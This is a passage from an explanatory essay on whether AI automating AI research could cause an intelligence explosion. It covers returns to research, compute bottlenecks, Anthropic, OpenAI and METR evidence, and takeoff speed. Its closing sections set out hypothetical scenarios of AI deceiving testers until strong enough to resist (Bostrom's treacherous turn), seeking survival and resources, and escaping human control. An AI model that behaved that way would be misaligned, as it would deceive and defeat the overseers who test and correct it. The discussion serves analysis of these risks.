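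Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were all above 1, and the highest was 1.89, for language models. But they are very critical of their own data. A count of papers about language misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", a way of passing information between distant layers of a network, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

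Chan and colleagues identify a more serious bias. Software improved while computing power was also growing quickly, and some software improvements only pay off in very large models. The estimates may therefore count gains that depended on new hardware as software progress, which would make the estimated r too high. They also give reasons why it could be too low. For example, the estimates leave out the training that developers do after a model has learned from text.

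Chan and colleagues nevertheless use these estimates to show how fast an explosion could be. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

This result depends strongly on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because people duplicate each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, it would take almost four years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon the speedup comes also depends on λ. The calculation is conservative in another respect, because it leaves out any immediate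 boost from adding millions of AI researchers.

### The Forethought models

Two 2025 papers from the research organisation Forethought argued in more detail for a software explosion. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI able to do all AI research could set off runaway progress without more chips. They compared the rate of software improvement in several fields with the growth in research effort, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4.

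In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress several years of progress into one. Their calculation begins after AI has taken over all the research, so it does not give the chance that the speed-up will happen by a particular date.

Davidson and Houlden's result depends mainly on three guesses: how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the remaining room for improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten, which they treat as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. They ran the model many times with different values drawn from such ranges. If the limit were only two factors of ten away, progress would stop after a short burst even if r were very high.

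These papers' calculations point the same way, but they aren't fully independent evidence. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. Davidson and Eth also helped write Chan's paper.

### A newer estimate

Most of these models assume that enough weak researchers can equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

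Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. A lasting explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

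The efficiency half is close to the earlier versions of r, but it concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train one, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. There is little direct evidence on running efficiency, so Tadepalli also draws on three estimates of training efficiency. The measurements differ widely. The last column divides each rate of progress by the growth rate of research staff, which Tadepalli estimates at about 2.4-fold a year.

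| What got more efficient | Improvement a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition networks | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only improvements that work at any scale | About 9% | 0.10 |

The low figure comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed 2,700-fold of it, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from the rest. If computing power stopped growing, much of the progress in software might therefore stop too. At the other extreme, the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use would imply an r of about 2.1.

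Tadepalli pools the four measurements and estimates r for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Here is that estimate beside the other published ones, including the 0.83 that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated from computer chess in 2024.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
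| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and fading.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were still needed for half of all research work, the next two doublings would reduce that share to 20% and then 8%. The estimated return is 3.45, well above the threshold, though the range again includes values below 1. Research that depends on long projects and judgement may be slower to automate than METR's self-contained tasks suggest.

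Tadepalli then tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges come from scattered and noisy evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is a more reliable result. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

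The model leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, which might make an explosion more likely. It also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which might prevent an explosion.

### The compute bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the supply of chips is fixed, adding more of these researchers may only make each one wait longer to run its tests. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is below 1, a shortage of either limits the usefulness of adding more of the other.

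Suppose that research labour and computing power each have a weight of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5. Research output is then

1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

where C is computing power and L is labour. If both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to about 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and output is 2. Even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research.

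A small change in the elasticity changes the result enormously. In each column, both weights are still 0.5 and computing power is still 1.

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

The 0.83 column matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which puts the ceiling at about thirty times today's pace. Five years of progress would take two months at that ceiling, compared with two and a half years at a ceiling of twice today's pace, so a bottleneck can exist without offering much protection.

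A commenter on the forum version of the article objects that the formula depends on where you start. He imagines a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical AI company employee. If Bob used the same formula, he would conclude that billions of superintelligences could speed up his research only by the same fixed factor, though ordinary companies already far outpace him. The weights in the formula have to reflect how scarce labour and chips are, and equal weights are just a convenient guess.

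Ho and Whitfill tried to base the weights on what companies spend. They estimated that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending went on computing power, which leaves labour with a weight of one-third. With that weight, doubling labour raises research output by only 26%, even if the elasticity is 1, which means there is no fixed ceiling. The weight also cuts the effective r by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

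They also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power, and their inputs imply an r of about 0.96 before this adjustment and 0.32 after it. Chan and colleagues used the unadjusted figures to calculate their tenfold speedup, and they say it assumes no other bottleneck. The case for an explosion is therefore much weaker if experiments need a lot of computing power that software can't replace.

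### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They compared prices with what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, and companies respond by using much more of it for each employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

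In their basic version, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that when staff become 10% more expensive relative to computing, companies use about 28% more computing per employee. An elasticity that high would make a software explosion possible, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model instead of counting raw computing power. Suppose a company has a hundred times as much computing power for research as before, but its largest model also takes a hundred times as much to train. The new measure stays the same, because the company can run no more full-sized experiments than it could at the start.

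With this change, the elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, and extra AI labour would achieve nothing without more chips.

The two versions disagree because computing became much cheaper over the decade while a full-sized experiment became much more expensive. The data are too weak to decide between them. There are only 27 yearly observations, and none includes a direct figure for research computing. The paper instead assumes that research computing was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and the paper acknowledges that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

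The basic estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe the results as similar, but 0.89 is below the crucial threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes values on both sides.

The answer depends mostly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better AI researchers might extend this. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. A company that tested new designs only on small models could easily overlook a similar advance.

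Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. This helps if researchers can keep testing ideas on models like last year's, but not if they must use models close to the newest. An improvement that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, and the next experiments then have to use models close to that one.

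### Waiting for results

Even with plenty of chips, research takes time. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The standard formula has no such limit, and economists have mostly tested it on economies that grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two means extrapolating far beyond those tests.

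Training is the longest wait. Chan and colleagues say a leading model can take three months or more to train. At four models a year, five years of progress could fit into one year only if each model were 15 months of progress ahead of the last. This is possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential even when every generation takes the same time, as long as each generation brings a larger gain than the one before. Slow training would then delay the takeoff but make it less continuous, with bigger steps between models.

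Developers can also shorten the wait by training an existing model further or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability. But if a new method halves the computing needed for a model, the company must choose between training that model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

Luuk (2026) uses a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* to show how waiting for tests to finish limits the value of intelligence. More intelligent simulated researchers are better at choosing which hypotheses to test, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it. A researcher that always picks the best available hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units,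 and 9.4 when each test took one.

The tenfold ceiling follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. The researchers can only choose from a list, whereas a clever scientist might design one experiment that settles ten questions, or find a faster way to test them. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is purely digital, and an AI can test a change to a short program in seconds. But if testing a training method requires a three-month run, the test is as slow as many laboratory experiments.

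## How much AI already contributes to AI research

These models mostly describe what would happen after AI takes over AI research, so it matters how close that is. No company publishes the share of its research effort that comes from AI, a figure that would show how close Bostrom's crossover is. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released figures on how much code AI writes and how many research tasks it handles, and in November METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

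### Code and tasks at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Chan and colleagues put the share in January 2025 in the low single digits. The Anthropic paper also reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

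Both figures measure the amount of code and leave out its value. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Counting code also leaves out other research work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

In September, Anthropic published a second measure, the R&D Automation Index, meant to cover all of its research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

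Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. The result would be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurement.

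As with test scores, the rise to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying progress if many similar tasks moved from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of progress, since one good decision about how to train a model may matter more than a hundred routine tests.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, so the agents outnumber them. But Bostrom weights effort by quality, so having more agents than people doesn't mean Anthropic has reached the crossover.

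### OpenAI's intern and two rejected papers

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't show how much help people gave, which could range from a one-line hint to several hours of repairs.

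OpenAI's use of computing power is another sign of how useful it finds AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it presumably considered the AI's work more valuable. But the statement doesn't include the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%.

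The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which would mean that the large gains on public tests haven't carried over to the work OpenAI's researchers need done. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

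In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter judges.

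Other tests have gone better for AI. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though they warn that workshops can be less strict than the main conference. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in real projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

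These results are compatible because an agent can be good at choosing the next step in a project that people have set up, and still be poor at turning an open question into a paper that experts accept. The second ability matters more for the crossover, because without it people would have to keep setting up the projects.

### Why automating most tasks may not speed up the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days of the work instantly. The project now takes 20 days, so research is five times as fast. A better AI would speed it up further only if it could also shorten the remaining 20 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

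| Share of the work AI takes over | Overall speed if AI does it instantly | Overall speed if AI does it ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

At Anthropic, Claude produces so much code that human review of it has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

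The limit on the speedup rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Automating the first half of the work can double the pace, but so can going from 98% to 99% automation. If AI takes over research at a steady rate, most of the acceleration could therefore come near the end. That would support a sudden takeoff, as long as AI can eventually do the last few per cent.

By the same arithmetic, reports of large gains in staff productivity don't imply equally large gains in the speed of progress. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thought doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both claims. Its author thinks a fivefold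 speedup in labour would double progress, and would expect AI advances much sooner if the staff's estimate were true.

Ho and Whitfill derived a one-third weight for labour from OpenAI's spending. With that weight, doubling the pace of progress would take eight times as much labour, and four times as much would raise the pace by about 60%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

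### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later found a bigger effect. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report the main conclusion, published on 5 November, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two years.

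Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated a speedup of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic had not previously found a sustained doubling. Its September estimate, published with Claude Opus 5.5, was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

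METR's conclusion seems to conflict with Epoch's index, where the leading score rose at about its usual rate between August 2025 and September 2026. But METR looked only at Anthropic and could include the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that someone with only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The internal models make that argument much harder to believe.

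However, METR measured tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of the findings.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In a summary republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says Anthropic redacted much of the material METR found most informative, so the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much, and noted METR's conclusion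 that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR's numbers give a rough estimate of how close the crossover is. If the pace doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI accounts for 25% to 50% of today's pace. AI's share would be 12% to 23% at the low end of METR's range (a speedup of 1.3) and 33% to 67% at the high end (a speedup of 3). Anthropic has therefore probably not reached the crossover, but it could already have passed it. This calculation ignores the help AI was already giving a year earlier. It also treats human and AI contributions as separate, though the agents would achieve much less without people to direct them.

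A year earlier, when the evidence was very different, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, that people had conceived every major new design, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating by itself. The first point still holds, since Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the research that Anthropic measured. METR's findings are strong evidence against the third.

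El Louadi also cited the fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This was weak evidence even then, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

### How strong the loop would have to be

AI can speed up research without making the process self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Whether this happens depends on three links, whose strengths they multiply together:

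- More research effort makes software more efficient. This is r, the returns to research, with computing power counted as part of the effort. They set it at 1 because effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year.
- More efficient software makes models more capable. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
- More capable models add to research effort. This link is the hardest to measure.

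With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency must double research effort, or progress slows. Since a doubling brings about 4.5 points, each point must add roughly 15% to research effort. Anthropic would meet this condition if a model one point better than its predecessor made research 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point, which is the paper's rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

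Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff time is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third, the gain falls to about 3% a point. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, well above the threshold.

The rate of software progress matters just as much. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, but it also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster since 2024, which would push the threshold back up. The available data are not enough to determine whether AI companies are above the threshold.

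A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9% a point, the loop's strength is about 0.56 of the threshold, so each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. METR's doubling could therefore come from a loop that would fade if people and chips stopped adding to it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a number that works like k in Fermi's pile, with development cycles in place of neutron generations. A measured speedup is a poor test of whether an explosion has begun, because an AI company could pass the threshold of 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could also be very fast below that threshold.

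Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stall. Even if AI is very good at making a model's basic calculations run faster, calculations that already use the hardware at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double in speed before something else limits progress. AI might also become much better at mathematics, coding and research on algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Narrow abilities would then accelerate, but the result would be well short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

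Chan and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, are somewhat more worried. They agree that AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. This is only partly independent support, since they cite Cunningham's paper for it.

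They conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence. Tasks that resist automation might not prevent it, because in one model they cite, automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. But they admit that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and warned that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

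### What researchers expect

AI Impacts asked about takeoff speed in its 2022 survey of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median chance of dramatically faster global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

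Most of these researchers therefore considered a takeoff of two years or less unlikely, even though the question counted those years from a very late point, when machines had already surpassed people at every task. But they answered before ChatGPT was released, and experts in machine learning aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much shorter takeoff. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI becomes better at coding than the best humans in March 2027, and general superintelligence follows at the end of the year. That gap of about nine months is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report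 puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide for a confident extrapolation.

Other forecasts estimate when AI research will speed up or become automatic, not how long the takeoff would last. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI automates research projects that last several months, and they think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

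## Why a sudden jump would call for precautions

If AI takes over AI research within a few years, how fast it then improves will determine how much time people have to respond. Suppose engineers take three months to notice a dangerous fault in an AI, governments take three more to agree on a rule, and developers take another six to fix the fault. If AI's ability doubles every two years, the AI in use at the end of that year will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one with the fault. If it doubles every month, the AI will be about 4,000 times as capable, and the fix may no longer work on it.

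Speed is dangerous only when a technology can do irreversible damage, because people then can't learn to control it by trial and error. A sudden jump would also leave people without warning, since the first AI to show a serious fault might be far more powerful than any they had tested.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's first argument is that a fast takeoff would probably leave one project ahead of its rivals. In *Superintelligence*, he defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how long its takeoff lasts compared with its rivals' lag. If the takeoff is shorter, the leader completes it before any rival has begun its own. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to leave several projects side by side and thought a moderate one could go either way.

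Suppose two projects improve in exactly the same way, but the second is six months behind. In each takeoff, ability doubles ten times, from human level to about 1,000 times that level.

| Length of takeoff | Doubling time | Rival's ability when the leader reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | Below human level, with almost six months to go |
| 5 months | Half a month | Below human level, with a month to go |
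| 20 months | 2 months | About 125 |
| 40 months | 4 months | About 350 |
| 30 years | 3 years | About 890 |

In the first two cases the leader has no serious rival. In the 20-month case it is eight times as able as its rival, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to dominate the world. In the 30-year case the leader is only 12% ahead.

Six months is a realistic lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But the lead may change during a takeoff. Rivals could shorten it by stealing the leader's software, and the leader could lengthen it by keeping its best AI for its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project,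 argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), using historical cases, that a lead could be decisive even without a jump. He has since said that the argument contained a big mistake.

A single project is also very small compared with the world. One estimate in the discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A commenter thought this was too high, since a project could steal resources or concentrate on overpowering armies. Christiano replied that a firm with a thousandfold gain would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize the firm's assets than to lose their own. He agreed that a very rapid change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised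 everyone. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

AI companies have become much larger since that discussion. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to match the billion-dollar team with its 10,000-fold gain.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether it could have done so. One of them cited Bostrom's point that people avoid large risks, so a government with an even chance of world domination or destruction would probably not act. An AI that was indifferent to risk might take that gamble, so American restraint in the 1940s is limited reassurance.

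### Why good behaviour may not be reassuring

Bostrom's second argument is that an obvious precaution, testing an AI in isolation and releasing it only if it behaves well, could fail. In an extract from his book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which vehicles and military robots become smarter and have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AIs are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment, and it behaves better as it becomes smarter. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a history of false alarms, a clear trend, excellent test results and large industries that want to go ahead.

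Bostrom thinks the trend could reverse without warning. A weak AI whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to cooperate, because people could otherwise shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it loses that reason, and its behaviour changes completely even though its goals have not. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

The AI doesn't have to care about its own survival. If it expects its makers to give its successor the same goal, it might accept being shut down, or malfunction in a way that misleads them into trusting the next system. It also doesn't have to plan a deception from the start. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. An earlier test couldn't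 have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet thought of it.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) expected critics to see the reasoning in this part of the book as weak. One difficulty is that good behaviour fits both a trustworthy AI and a treacherous one. A test can still count in an AI's favour, unless every treacherous AI could hide its intentions perfectly. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is treacherous. If such an AI would always pass their test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it would give itself away half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and passing five independent tests of this kind lowers it to about 0.3%. In practice the tests would not be independent, since an AI that fools one may well fool the others.

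The value of testing depends on whether AIs go through a period when they try to deceive people but are bad at it. A continuous takeoff would probably include such a period, and people could study the failed attempts, but a sudden jump might skip it.

### Minsky, Hawking and Yampolskiy on control

The 1970 *Life* article, whose quotations from Minsky are of doubtful accuracy, also considers whether people could just unplug a computer that gets out of hand. According to Darrach, Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, only about three years behind, would then have the United States at their mercy. He and Papert thought that people would have to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of such systems. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that once computers had control,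 "we might never get it back".

This argument is good whoever made it, and it doesn't depend on a sudden jump or a superintelligence. A country could come to rely on AI over thirty years, one useful system at a time, and realize only at the end that switching the systems off would do too much harm.

Hawking worried about the goals an AI might have. He wrote, in answers that Tegmark reproduces, that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants, but will still flood an anthill in the way. He added that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gain resources, whatever its final goal, because both would help it achieve that goal. People could lose their own resources as a result.

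Hawking also thought it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, so the research should begin at once and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". If the research takes twenty years and human-level AI arrives in ten, researchers will still need ten more years when the takeoff begins. They could finish during a slow takeoff but not during a fast one.

Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can fully control a superintelligence, however long the research lasts. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under the strictest control would stop at once, in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible one would wait for a safe place, and a cleverer one might guess that the passenger wanted a toilet and drive to the next services. A car that took full responsibility might drive the passenger to a gym unasked, because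 the exercise would be good for them. The results may improve at each step, but the passenger has less control. A slower takeoff would only delay this problem, which helps to explain why he prefers narrow tools.

McCarthy was more relaxed about control. In September 1976 he sent Minsky comments on a draft paper that discussed science-fiction scenarios. He thought Minsky underestimated how much storytelling distorts writers' ideas about AI. A story needs a conflict between roughly equal sides, important stakes, and a hero whose efforts decide the outcome. The writer also has to keep the characters from thinking of some idea until the climax, though in reality most people would often have thought of it years earlier.

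For cases like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, McCarthy proposed that people distinguish programs that give advice from programs with the power to act, and not give that power to a program they don't understand well if its actions could cause a disaster. He also thought it would be difficult and inappropriate to give computers humanlike motives. It seemed attainable to make them obedient and require them to tell the user all the consequences of any action they proposed. McCarthy claimed only that the dangers of AI would differ from those in fiction, not that AI would be free of danger.

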